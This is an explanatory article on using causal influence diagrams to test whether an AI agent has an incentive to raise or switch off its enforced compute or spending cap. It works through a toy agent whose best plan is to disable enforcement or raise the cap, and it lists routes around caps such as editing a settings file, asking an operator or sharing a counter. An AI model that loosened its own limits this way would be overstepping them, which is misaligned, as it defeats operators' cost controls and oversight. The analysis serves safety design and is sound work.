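# Does an AI agent have a reason to loosen its own resource cap? Analysis with causal influence diagrams

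## Enforced budgets and causal influence diagrams

A resource cap is an upper limit on the compute, time or money an AI agent can use, enforced by the agent's environment regardless of the agent's objective. An AI agent is a system that chooses a series of actions to pursue an objective, such as a language model that writes and runs code until it finishes a task. Developers and cloud customers set caps to limit their costs. A cap can also prevent an agent from reaching a result it would otherwise have reached, so the agent may have a reason to get the cap raised or switched off. Causal influence diagrams are graphs of causes and effects that mark an agent's decisions and the quantity it maximises. Analysts can use them to look for such a reason in the system's design before observing the agent's behaviour.

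### Hard caps and resource penalties

Most people know hard caps as a billing setting. The software blogger Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, describes a hard cap as the instruction "after $X/month, cut this thing off and return errors". A soft cap only sends a warning email. Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, lets a project's owner set a monthly spending limit. When the project reaches that limit, AWS pauses it and stops its resources. Anyone with access to the project can see the limit, but only owners can change it, and an owner restarts a paused project by raising it. Google Cloud's spend caps, which Nambi (2026) announced in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, block further paid use of a service until someone lifts the cap manually. These limits cut software off whether or not its objective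 mentions money.

A resource penalty, by contrast, is part of the objective. In reinforcement learning, where a system adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward, the designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of a resource the agent uses. The agent can still use any amount of the resource, but using more lowers its reward.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language-model agents under both arrangements, mostly on tasks where the agent writes Python to operate simulated apps. Four of their schemes show where a limit can sit. Take a budget of 10 steps and a task that the agent can solve in 12:

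| Scheme | What happens at the budget | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trunc | The run ends | 0: the task is unfinished |
| Gate | The run continues and the agent solves the task | 0: the run went over budget |
| Gate-Neg | The run continues and the agent solves the task | −1: the run went over budget |
| Linear-Cost | The run continues and the agent solves the task | Credit for success, minus a charge for 12 steps |

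Only Trunc contains a hard cap. Gate is easy to confuse with it because both give zero here and the terminology overlaps. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "hard budget constraint" for a term in the score, which makes the reward equal to the quality of the answer if total cost stays within the budget, and zero otherwise.

If the mechanism that ends runs under Trunc breaks, an agent that finishes the task at step 12 scores 1, because the score still depends only on whether the agent solved the task. Gate has no such mechanism. An agent under Gate could gain from the extra two steps only if the budget figure or the step count in its reward calculation changed. That would be reward tampering, which has its own literature.

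A penalty also leaves compliance up to the agent. Lamb and colleagues measured how often agents finished within budget when nothing cut them off. Before any extra training, the larger of their two models did so in fewer than half of its episodes across the range of token budgets, although the prompt stated the total and remaining budget at every turn. The better penalties improved on that, but none produced perfect compliance in every setting. Agents trained under the cut-off (Trunc) solved fewer tasks within budget on average than those trained with Gate. They fell an average of 7.56 percentage points short of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.33 points for Gate. An operator could reasonably train with a penalty and still deploy under a cap, in which case the agent faces both.

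### How a limit becomes an obstacle

If an agent's objective counts only finished tasks, the cap matters to the agent only because it affects how many tasks the agent finishes.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. When Lamb and colleagues counted successes regardless of budget, agents that spent more on average generally solved more tasks. This held for both model sizes and for steps, tokens and calls to outside tools. But the agents had received different stated budgets, so we can't infer from this association how a few more steps would have affected any particular run. Lamb and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a larger allowance of tool calls did not, by itself, improve a search agent's results. In their own experiments, the success curves of the better methods often converged at generous budgets, where the limit had less effect.

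A *binding cap* is one that lowers the best result the agent can reach. If the cap is higher than any amount the agent could benefit from using, it is not binding, and removing it would change nothing. A penalty can also keep a cap from binding, because if the objective subtracts enough for each step, the agent does best by stopping well before the cap.

An agent may be able to plan around a binding cap but not change it. Suppose two agents work on the same task in the same cloud project, one with an ordinary member's permissions and the other with an owner's credentials. The spending limit hinders both equally, but only the agent with the owner's credentials can raise it. A causal influence diagram therefore represents the cap's effect on the result separately from the agent's ability to change the cap.

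### The parts of a causal influence diagram

Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, use the example of a lawn. Mr Jones sees whether it is raining, decides whether to run the sprinkler, and wants the grass to be green. The diagram has three nodes:

- *Rain* is a chance node, a variable that the environment settles.
- *Sprinkler* is a decision node, a variable that the agent settles.
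- *Grass* is a utility node, the quantity that the agent maximises. In a diagram with several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum.

The arrows from rain to grass and from sprinkler to grass stand for causal influence. The arrow from rain to sprinkler is an *information link*, which means that Jones knows whether it is raining when he decides. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) draws information links as dotted arrows and causal links as solid ones, with circles for chance nodes, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point.

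If no chain of arrows leads from one variable to another, the first cannot influence the second. An arrow only makes influence possible, since the rule that determines whether the grass is wet could give the same result whether the sprinkler is on or off.

The graph specifies structure but not quantities. Adding the functions and probabilities needed for calculations produces a *structural causal influence model*. In the lawn example, it rains with probability 30 per cent, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. The model leaves out the sprinkler's function because Jones, the agent, supplies it by choosing a *policy*, a rule that assigns a choice (or a probability for each choice) to each observation he might make. An *optimal policy* is any policy with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of utility.

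Green grass scores 1 and any other grass scores 0. The last column below adds a second utility node, not in the original example, which subtracts 0.1 whenever the sprinkler runs.

| Policy | Expected utility | With a water charge of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never run the sprinkler | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Run it only in rain | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Run it only when dry | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Always run it | 1.00 | 0.90 |

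Without the charge, two of these policies tie for best. Because such ties are common, the formal definitions of incentives refer to *all* optimal policies, not just one. With the charge, only "run it only when dry" remains optimal. The water charge is a resource penalty because it changes which policy is best for Jones without changing what the sprinkler can do. A timer that shut off the water after ten minutes would be a cap and would need its own node.

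The remaining idea is *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside and overriding its usual causes. Suppose Jones runs the sprinkler only when it is dry. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler running can conclude that it is not raining, so their probability of rain drops from 30 per cent to zero. If the neighbour turns the sprinkler on instead, the probability stays at 30 per cent. This intervention, written do(sprinkler = on), affects only what is downstream of the sprinkler, and rain is upstream.

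When a causal model includes agents, the effect of an intervention also depends on whether the agent learns of it in time to choose a different policy. If an operator announces a higher cap before work starts, the agent may plan differently, but if the operator raises the cap halfway through without telling the agent, the agent continues its old plan under the new limit.

This analysis depends on a sensible choice of variables. One reader of the post by Hammond and colleagues objected that someone has to divide the world into parts before causal claims make sense, and that an AI system might divide it differently. The reply was that the variables do amount to a frame of reference, and that each one needs a well-defined way to be read and set. A cap meets that standard fairly well, because its level is a number on a settings page that an owner can read and change.

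### The idea of an instrumental control incentive

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable when the agent can affect the variable and the variable affects what the agent maximises. In a later post of the same series, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe such variables as those an agent is "both able and willing to control".

With the water charge in place, Jones's expected utility would rise from 0.93 to 1 if it always rained, but he has no instrumental control incentive over the rain because his sprinkler doesn't affect the weather. He also has no such incentive over a newspaper left on the lawn. The sprinkler soaks it every time, but only as a side effect, since a wet newspaper makes no difference to the grass. Jones does have an instrumental control incentive over soil moisture, because the sprinkler raises it and moister soil turns the grass green, which is why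 he waters the lawn.

For harder cases, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable if its utility would depend on how it chose to influence that variable, were it able to do so independently of all its other effects on the world. The paper also gives a test that needs only the arrows of the diagram. In its example, a system recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts can shift a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system has an instrumental control incentive over the shifted opinions. It has no such incentive over the user's original opinions, which also affect clicks, because no post can change them.

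The definition of this incentive concerns the policies that score best, and it assumes nothing about the agent's desires, awareness or intentions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes the concept as what the agent "wants" to influence, but it keeps the word in quotation marks. A given agent also may not act on the incentive. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues expect such incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them.

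### Where the framework comes from

Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams in decision analysis to help people make better decisions. The arrows in these diagrams need not represent causes. The causal reading and the treatment of interventions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls discussions with Tom Everitt in 2019 about how Pearl's models might be relevant to AI safety.

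That year Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, combined the two traditions and reversed the usual purpose. They took the agent's objective as given and asked which variables it would gain from observing and which it would gain from setting. The second question includes variables the agent cannot influence, like Jones's rain. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, narrowed it to variables the agent can influence. In their example, a lecturer can change attendance by choosing whether to put a lecture online, but cannot change whether students are sick.

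*Agent Incentives* brought this work together in 2021, and the researchers' own organisation, the Causal Incentives Working Group, now lists the earlier papers as superseded. The "control incentive" of the older papers was renamed an "instrumental control incentive". In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain that the new name separates control that serves the objective from control that is a by-product. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, released software that runs the graphical tests automatically. The framework is still used, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), to formalise the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

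The published applications closest to a cap concern reward functions, which an agent might alter to raise its score, and user preferences, which a recommender might shift to get more clicks. Researchers have proposed remedies for both. Other applications deal with fairness and with whether an agent will accept interruption or shutdown. None of these works analyses an enforced budget. But the theorems in *Agent Incentives* hold for any diagram with a single decision, whatever its variables represent, so one of the variables can be a cap. The results below apply these theorems to caps, and Everitt, Carey and their colleagues have not stated these results.

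## Drawing the diagram of an agent under a cap

Suppose an agent scores one point for each hour it works on a task, up to ten points, and the environment cuts it off after six hours. At the start, the agent chooses one of three plans:

- *Work*: work on the task until it has ten points or the cap stops it.
- *Raise*: spend one hour raising the cap by three hours, then work.
- *Disable*: spend two hours switching off the enforcement, then work.

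The hours an agent spends raising the cap or disabling its enforcement count against the cap. An agent that raises the cap gets nine hours, uses one to make the change and works for the other eight. An agent that disables enforcement spends two hours doing so and then works for ten, so it uses twelve hours while the settings page still shows a cap of six. Leaving the cap alone scores 6, raising it scores 8 and disabling enforcement scores 10. The cap is binding, since without it the agent would score 10 just by working.

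### Nodes and arrows

Besides its decision and utility nodes, the diagram needs a node for each variable in between whose role the analyst wants to examine. Seven nodes are enough here:

| Node | Meaning | Work | Raise | Disable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D, decision | The agent's plan | work | raise | disable |
| B, cap level | The limit in hours when task work begins | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| M, enforcement state | Whether the cut-off mechanism is working | on | on | off |
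| Q, meter | Hours on record when task work begins | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R, resource use | Hours the agent then spends on the task | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Y, task result | Amount of the task completed | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| U, utility | Points | 6 | 8 | 10 |

D has arrows to B, M and Q because the choice of plan can change all three. B, M and Q each have an arrow to R. While enforcement is on, the agent can work only for the time remaining under the cap, so R is the smaller of B − Q and 10. When enforcement is off, R is 10 regardless of B and Q. The last two arrows run from R to Y and from Y to U.

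Y and U have the same values in this example, but keeping them as separate nodes makes it easy to represent a resource penalty by adding an arrow from R to U.

In a real system, each hour the agent uses changes the meter reading, and the meter eventually stops the agent from using more hours. Arrows from R to Q and from Q back to R would form a loop, which causal influence diagrams don't allow. The example avoids the loop by defining Q as the reading at the moment task work begins.

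There are no information links into D. The agent knows that the cap starts at six hours, but the diagram doesn't need a node for this because it never varies. If the operator set different caps for different tasks, the diagram would need a node for the starting cap, with an arrow to B. It would also need an information link from that node to D if the agent could read the starting cap before choosing. B can't have an information link to D, because it describes the cap after the agent has acted.

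### Enforcement as a function or a node

An analyst could leave M out and build enforcement into the function for R. With an extra arrow from D to R, this function could return ten hours whenever the plan is *disable*. The scores would still be 6, 8 and 10, and disabling would still be the best plan. But incentive tests apply to variables, and this diagram has no variable for enforcement. The analyst could find that the agent has a reason to influence R, its hours of work, but so does an agent that simply does its job.

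Leaving out the arrow from D to R as well would assume that the agent can't affect enforcement. The *disable* plan would then waste two hours and score 4, and *raise* would look best with 8. If the agent can affect enforcement, this diagram wrongly ranks *disable*, the highest-scoring plan, below *raise*. Enforcement therefore belongs inside a function only when none of the agent's possible actions could change it.

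Everitt and colleagues dealt with the same problem in their paper on reward tampering. The standard model of reinforcement learning has a fixed reward function, so it can't represent an agent changing that function. Everitt et al. added a variable for the reward function in use at each step. Its next value can depend on the current function, the state of the environment, the agent's action and the reward function the user intends.

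In the paper's example, an agent on a grid pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Two tiles hold the rewards per diamond and per rock, and the agent can switch these numbers between −1 and +1 by standing on the tiles. The user wants only diamonds, but an agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action, through the altered reward function, to the reward. The paper also represents the reward function's inputs as variables. In the diagram of a cap, M corresponds to the reward function and Q to its input.

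The user in that example can also correct the reward function, so a change to it isn't always tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore list the conditions under which the user expects the function to end up correct, and define tampering as breaking those conditions. A cap needs a similar list because some operators want agents to request more time through an approved form, and the arrow from D to B looks the same whether the agent used the form or edited the settings without permission.

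*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses *mechanised graphs*, which give each variable an extra parent representing the rule that determines it. For a decision, this parent represents the agent's policy. For any other variable, it represents the function or probabilities that determine the variable. R would therefore get a parent representing the enforcement rule.

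M is still necessary in a mechanised graph. Arrows can run from a rule to its own variable or to another rule, but never from an ordinary variable to a rule, so an action the agent takes during a task can't change a rule node. If the agent can switch off enforcement during the task, M has to remain an ordinary variable.

Mechanised graphs show what an agent's policy adapts to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose the operator rebuilds the enforcement so that it cuts the agent off regardless of M, and the agent can learn this before choosing a plan. Disabling now scores 4, so the best plan changes to *raise*. The mechanised graph shows this dependence as an arrow from the rule for R to the agent's policy.

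### Budgets over several steps

Splitting the task into one-hour steps makes the diagram more realistic. Each step has its own decision, cap level, enforcement state, meter reading and resource use. An hour of use raises the next meter reading, which helps determine whether the agent gets another hour. All the arrows point forward in time, so the diagram no longer has a loop between use and the meter. The cap level and enforcement state at each step depend on their previous values and on what the agent just did. M also needs a third value, "half disabled", because disabling takes two steps. Everitt and colleagues draw most of their multi-step diagrams with three steps, which is enough to show how one step affects the next.

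The theorems in *Agent Incentives* require a diagram with a single decision. The running example meets this condition by treating the choice of a whole plan as one decision. *Disable*, for instance, stands for two hours of disabling followed by ten hours of work. Everitt and colleagues say that a single decision can represent the choice of a policy for a multi-step problem. They also mention another method, from earlier work by Shachter, which fixes the agent's policy at every later step so that only the decision under study remains open. Each later decision then becomes a chance node, because the fixed policy determines how it depends on what the agent observes.

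The answer can depend on which policy the analyst fixes for the agent's later decisions. If the agent will complete any change it has started and then work for as long as it can, its first move leads to 6, 8 or 10 points, as before. If it will instead stop after six hours of task work whatever the cap, all three first moves lead to 6 points, so the agent gains nothing from a looser cap.

Fixing the later steps to the best available policy can also mislead. An agent that works for the first hour can still spend the next two disabling enforcement, work for nine more, and earn 10 points. It also earns 10 by disabling enforcement immediately, so analyzing only the first decision shows no advantage in doing so, even though the agent's score depends on loosening the cap at some point. The analyst has to repeat the analysis at later steps or compare whole plans.

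### How real enforcement changes the graph

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which language-model agents ran up unplanned costs, drawn from public issue reports filed between 2023 and 2026 about 21 software projects. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Khan added 47 related entries, such as requests for missing budget features, and sorted all 110 by mechanism. Retry loops accounted for 27 entries. The main problem was the lack of a proper overall budget control in 12 entries, and agents delegating work to other agents in 11. None of Khan's eight categories is for agents that change their own limits.

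These counts are rough, since a second rater agreed only moderately with the sorting. They also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for their past budget problems. The catalogue does show that enforcement often fails without any action against it, so a realistic model of M or R may need some chance of failure under every plan.

Khan also ran a retry-loop task under several kinds of enforcement, with a cap of two cents. Three of the mechanisms limited the number of steps or turns, and two tracked cost. Agents overspent in all 30 runs under each of these five. They never overspent under Khan's own mechanism, which reserves an upper estimate of a call's cost before allowing the call. The 30 runs were nearly identical by design, so they demonstrate how the mechanisms work but not how often they would fail in practice. Each design implies a different graph:

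| Enforcement | When the check happens | Change to the graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on steps or turns | Before the next step | Q counts steps, and the cost of a step has no arrow to Q |
| Cost tracker | After each call returns | Each call's cost reaches Q too late to stop that call, so spending can pass B |
| Reservation | Before each call | A new node, the call's estimated cost, helps determine whether the call runs |
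| Unlocked counter shared by several agents | Before each call, using a reading that may be out of date | Several agents' decisions affect one Q, but each check uses an earlier value of it |

Reservation can stop an agent well short of its cap if the estimates are high. In one of Khan's tests, the mechanism allowed 22 of 40 tasks and blocked the other 18 after the agent had spent about 4 cents of a 5-cent budget. The agent's effective cap is therefore lower than B, by an amount that depends on the estimates.

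Khan reproduced the shared-counter problem with three agents working at once under a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each agent's call cost 23 units. All three checked the counter before any had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69 units. When Khan added a lock and reserved 31 units per call, only one call went through. In another version, Khan split the budget equally among the agents. At 60 units, no agent's share covered the reservation, and at 100 units all three could run. In the graph, splitting the budget replaces the shared counter with three separate counters, so one agent's spending no longer affects another's limit.

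A check before each call can also make the executed action differ from the one the agent chose. Kenton and colleagues represent the executed action with a separate node between the agent's decision and its effects. Their example comes from *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), which studies agents whose decisions a person can override. Langlois and Everitt also point out that the causal structure a learning algorithm optimises may differ from the structure that generates its data. For instance, if developers discard every training run that the cap cut short, the remaining data will contain no run in which the cap stopped the agent. An analyst needs to decide whether the diagram describes the deployed system or the problem that training solves.

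Where the counter runs determines which arrows leave D. If it runs in the same program as the agent, and the agent can execute code there, the diagram needs arrows from D to Q and M. Khan notes that callers outside the protected code can always bypass checks on the customer's side, but the customer's code can't bypass a cap on the provider's own servers.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, put the counter in a gateway that handles all the agent's model and tool calls. The gateway reserves tokens before each model call and records actual use afterwards. The operator's system holds the ledger, the budget rules and the access credentials, so the graph has no arrow from D to M, and the agent can change Q only by using tokens. These missing arrows are assumptions. Chen and colleagues designed the system to defend against outsiders who feed an agent bloated or misleading tool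 outputs, and they exclude cases where someone bypasses the gateway or compromises its host.

Two routes to the cap level remain even in this design. The gateway's host bases each subtask's budget on a statistical estimate or the size of the first request, whichever is larger, and adds a margin. An agent that could lengthen its first request might therefore get a larger budget, within fixed ceilings. Whether it can do so depends on how much of that request the host writes.

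A subtask that exhausts its budget may also draw on a recovery pool, which the whole run shares and nothing can refill. In the running example, the operator might hold back one of the six hours for recovery. The agent would start with a working cap of five hours, and if it used them all, it could get the sixth hour but never a seventh. The diagram for this case needs one node for the working cap, which the agent can affect by using up its hours, and another for the total cap, which it can't affect.

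### Common drawing errors

The route through the operator may be the easiest to miss. An agent without permission to change its cap can still write to someone who has it. The diagram then needs a node for the operator's response, with an arrow from D and an arrow to B. Suppose *raise* means spending an hour on a request that the operator grants half the time. The agent scores 8 if the operator agrees and 5 if not, so it averages 6.5, which is still more than the 6 points from working. Asking would have the higher average score whenever the chance of approval exceeded one in three.

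Shared files can create another hidden route. If the enforcement program reads the cap from a settings file in the agent's working directory, the agent can affect B by editing that file, perhaps while tidying the project for unrelated reasons. The diagram should show the file as a node between D and B, or at least include a direct arrow from D to B.

Other agents may share the meter or have permission to change the cap. In Hammond and colleagues' multi-agent diagrams, each agent has its own decision and utility nodes. To use the single-decision theorems, an analyst can fix the other agents' policies, which turns their decisions into chance nodes. The result then holds only for those policies.

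A single system can contain more than one agent. In a common reinforcement learning design, a "critic" predicts the reward from each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues discuss an apparently reasonable diagram of this system that treats only the critic as an agent, with accurate predictions as its objective. That diagram implies that the system has no reason to influence the reward, but the system as a whole does. Drawing the critic and actor as a single agent corrects the mistake. The same mistake could occur in a diagram of an agent that has one component for forecasting costs and another for doing the work.

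A diagram with plausible arrows can also mislead if one rule depends on another. *Agent Incentives* proposed a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and concluded from its diagram that the recommender had no incentive to shift those opinions. Kenton and colleagues objected that developers usually train such models on past users' behaviour, so the predictions would reflect how posts change people's opinions, and the recommender's policy would adapt to that. They conclude that incentive tests on ordinary diagrams are reliable only when no non-decision variable's rule depends on another rule. An operator who sets next month's cap from last month's use breaks this condition, because the agent's policy then affects the rule for B. Chen and colleagues also estimate budgets from earlier runs, but they freeze the estimates before deployment.

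Experiments can catch some of these errors. Kenton and colleagues describe a procedure that holds all variables but two fixed, changes one of the two and checks whether the other responds. If it responds under any setting of the fixed variables, the diagram needs an arrow from the first to the second. With enforcement on and the meter at zero, raising the cap B from 6 to 9 raises R from 6 to 9. With enforcement off, R stays at 10, so a tester who tried only that setting would miss the arrow from B to R. The procedure would reveal a forgotten settings file, as a direct effect of D on B, only if the tester tried the action that edits the file.

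### Software for drawing diagrams

PyCID, a Python library by Fox and colleagues, builds a diagram from a list of arrows (eight in the running example) and the names of the decision and utility nodes. It can then draw the diagram and run the incentive tests on it. If the user also supplies the functions and probabilities, PyCID can find the best policy and its expected utility, which are *disable* and 10 in the running example. As of August 2025, the latest change to the library's code repository was from September 2023.

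Language models can produce diagrams too. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models a task description, a list of possible actions and functions based on PyCID for adding nodes and arrows. The model draws a diagram, consults it before acting and can revise it after each step. On a benchmark of harmful coding tasks, GPT-4o agents refused 47 per cent of the tasks with this method and 31 per cent with the benchmark's own safety prompt.

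Those results measure how safely the agents behaved, not how accurate their diagrams were. The method automatically checks diagrams for structural faults such as loops and disconnected parts, but a diagram of a capped agent that left out the operator would still pass.

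## Testing for an incentive over the cap and its enforcement

An analyst can use the diagram's arrows alone to test where an instrumental control incentive is possible, or use the arrows and the numbers together to test whether a particular system has one. In the running example, the two tests give different results for the cap level.

### The formal definition

A plan usually changes several things at once. *Disable*, for example, switches enforcement off and also puts two hours on the meter. To test whether the agent has an incentive over enforcement, the analyst has to isolate the part of the plan's effect that runs through enforcement.

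Everitt and colleagues do this in *Agent Incentives* with a *nested counterfactual*, a hypothetical with another hypothetical inside it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, illustrate the idea with a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. Suppose the lecturer keeps the lecture offline, but attendance is what it would have been with the lecture online. Only attendance has changed, so any difference in the results comes through attendance.

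The same calculation for the enforcement state M, with a cap of six hours, goes as follows:

1. Find the best plan and its score. This is *disable*, which scores 10.
2. Pick another plan, such as *work*, and find the value M would have had under it. Enforcement would have stayed on.
3. Return to *disable* and keep all its other effects, but set M to "on". The cap level is six and the meter reads two, because the agent still spent two hours on its attempt.
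4. Recalculate the score. The agent has four hours left for the task, so it scores 4.
5. Compare the two scores. They differ (10 and 4), so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over enforcement.

In a later post, Everitt and colleagues describe the same test by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One affects the world only through the variable under test, and the other affects everything else. Here the second copy stays at *disable*, and changing the first from *disable* to *work* lowers the score from 10 to 4.

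Definition 17 of *Agent Incentives* states this for any variable X. Write X(d) for the value X would take if the agent chose d, and o for what the agent observes before it decides. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X, given o, if for every optimal policy

E(U with X set to X(d) | o) ≠ E(U | o)

where E is the expected value under that policy and U is total utility. The printed definition doesn't say which d to use. Hammond and colleagues supply the missing words in their restatement, where the inequality has to hold for *some* d. A single alternative that changes the expected score is therefore enough, but each optimal policy must have one. In the running example the agent observes nothing that varies and nothing is random, so o drops out and the expected score is just the score.

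The inequality can go in either direction. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes the definition as a test of whether optimal policies would "benefit (or suffer)" from control over the variable through the decision. The difference can also be larger than the agent's gain from disabling enforcement. Here, the agent loses 6 points when enforcement is set back to "on", but disabling it gained only 4 points over working normally, because in the hypothetical case the agent has also wasted two hours.

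### The path criterion

Theorem 18 of the same paper gives a test that needs no numbers. A diagram with one decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. "Admits" means that at least one model with the diagram's arrows contains the incentive.

The "only if" half, called soundness, has a short proof. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent chooses, so replacing X with X(d) changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, then changing X can't change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal, whatever the policy, functions and probabilities are.

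Proving the "if" half, called completeness, requires an example for every diagram that has such a path. Everitt and colleagues construct one by making each variable on the path copy the one before it and fixing all the others at zero. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its choice passes unchanged along the path to the utility node. The only optimal choice is 1, which scores 1. If the agent chose 1 but X took the value it would have had under a choice of 0, the score would be 0, so the incentive exists. When the path runs through the cap level, this model describes an agent whose score depends only on whether it raises the cap.

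Completeness means that any test using only the arrows would be wrong about some model if it excluded more variables. A path may still create no incentive in the system at hand, since the system's real functions may be very different from those in the copying model.

In the running example, the cap level, enforcement state, meter, resource use, task result and utility all lie on paths from the decision to the utility, so the diagram allows an incentive over each of them. The criterion is more useful when arrows are missing, because it can then rule incentives out. The project member from the first section can see the spending limit but not change it, so no path leads from the decision to the cap level, and no choice of numbers could create an incentive over it. There is also no incentive over an activity log that the agent fills but nobody reads, because no path leads from the log to the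 score.

Published uses of the theorem sometimes treat an incentive that the diagram admits as one that the agent has. *MONA* (2025) applies the theorem to a training method that optimises each action for its immediate results, with an overseer's approval standing in for the long-term consequences. Its main theorem states that an agent trained this way "has" a control incentive over the rewards for its action and the state right after it, but not over later states and rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one over all of them. If the diagram is right, the proof guarantees that the first agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards, but it shows only that the diagrams admit the other incentives.

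*MONA* analyses one action at a time, which fits a theorem about single decisions. No comparable theorem in these papers covers several decisions. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved the first complete criterion of this kind for several decisions, but it concerns which variables an agent would gain from observing, and they left instrumental control incentives to future work. The running example treats a whole plan as one decision, which loses some detail, as Everitt and colleagues point out. The analyst learns that the agent has an incentive over enforcement, but not at which hour it has one.

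### A cap of six hours

With a cap of six, *disable* is the only best plan, and the calculation above found an incentive over enforcement. The agent has no instrumental control incentive over the cap level, because no alternative plan gives the level a value that changes the score. Under *work* the level would be six, as it is under *disable*. Under *raise* it would be nine, but substituting nine while the agent follows *disable* leaves enforcement off, so the agent still works for ten hours and scores 10.

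This is an example of a path without an incentive. The level could matter to the agent, but the best plan makes it irrelevant.

An operator who sees these results might put enforcement out of the agent's reach, which removes the arrow from D to M, but leave the cap setting unprotected. The best plan is then *raise*, which scores 8. If the cap level were what it would be under *work*, the agent would have six hours, minus the one it spent on the attempt, and would score 5. Because the scores differ, the agent now has an incentive over the cap level, even though the operator changed only enforcement. It has no incentive over enforcement, because its plan no longer affects enforcement.

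With enforcement protected, the agent now has an incentive to change the cap's level instead. The protection still helps the operator, because it lowers the agent's best result from 10 to 8. But the earlier finding of "no incentive over the level" held only while the agent had a better way around the cap, so the operator would have to repeat the test after every change to the system, including those that make it safer.

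### Incentives an operator should expect

Some positive results are harmless. With a cap of six and *disable* as the best plan, setting resource use to its value under *work* lowers the score from 10 to 6, so the agent has an incentive over resource use. An agent that can change neither the cap nor its enforcement also has this incentive, because its best plan is *work*, and setting resource use to its value under *disable* lowers the score from 6 to 4. Both agents have the incentive because they earn points by working, which is what the operator wants. They have an incentive over the task result for the same reason.

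When enforcement is out of reach and the agent raises the cap, the meter reads one at the start of the task. Under *work* it would read zero, and with that reading the agent would have nine hours instead of eight, changing its score from 8 to 9. This satisfies the definition, which requires only that the scores differ, even though the agent's plan uses up the hour and the agent didn't raise the cap in order to put it on the meter.

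Ward and colleagues define a related concept, *intention*, that excludes such losses. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for it if guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If *work* came with a cap level of nine, it would score 9, more than the 8 from *raise*, so the agent intends the higher cap. If *work* came with a meter reading of one, it would score only 5, so the agent doesn't intend the meter reading. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same path criterion as an instrumental control incentive. The diagram therefore can't distinguish the two concepts, and an analyst who finds an incentive over the meter has to check the numbers to see whether the agent gains or loses through it.

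### A cap of eight hours

With a cap of eight hours and every option available to the agent again, *work* scores 8. *Raise* lifts the cap to eleven hours. Raising it takes one hour, which leaves ten, so the agent finishes the task and scores 10. *Disable* also scores 10, so *raise* and *disable* are both optimal.

The definition requires the scores to differ under every optimal policy. If the agent chooses *raise*, returning the cap level to eight with one hour on the meter would lower its score from 10 to 7. If it chooses *disable*, the level makes no difference to its score. Turning enforcement back on would lower the score to 6 for an agent that chose *disable*, but an agent that chose *raise* scores 10 whether enforcement is on or off. Each variable fails the test under one of the two optimal policies, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over either.

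The two negative results are a poor reason for the operator to relax, because every optimal plan loosens the cap. They mean only that the agent can do without either method by using the other.

Testing the two variables together solves the problem. The definition covers a single variable, but as *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* notes, a set of variables is the same thing as one variable whose values are sets. The analyst can merge the level and the enforcement state into a node with values such as "eight hours, on" and apply the definition to it. The table gives the agent's score when one or both variables take the values they would have under *work*:

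| Situation | Optimal plan | Actual score | Level replaced | Enforcement replaced | Both replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap of 6 | *disable* | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Cap of 6, enforcement out of reach | *raise* | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Cap of 8 | *raise* | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Cap of 8 | *disable* | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

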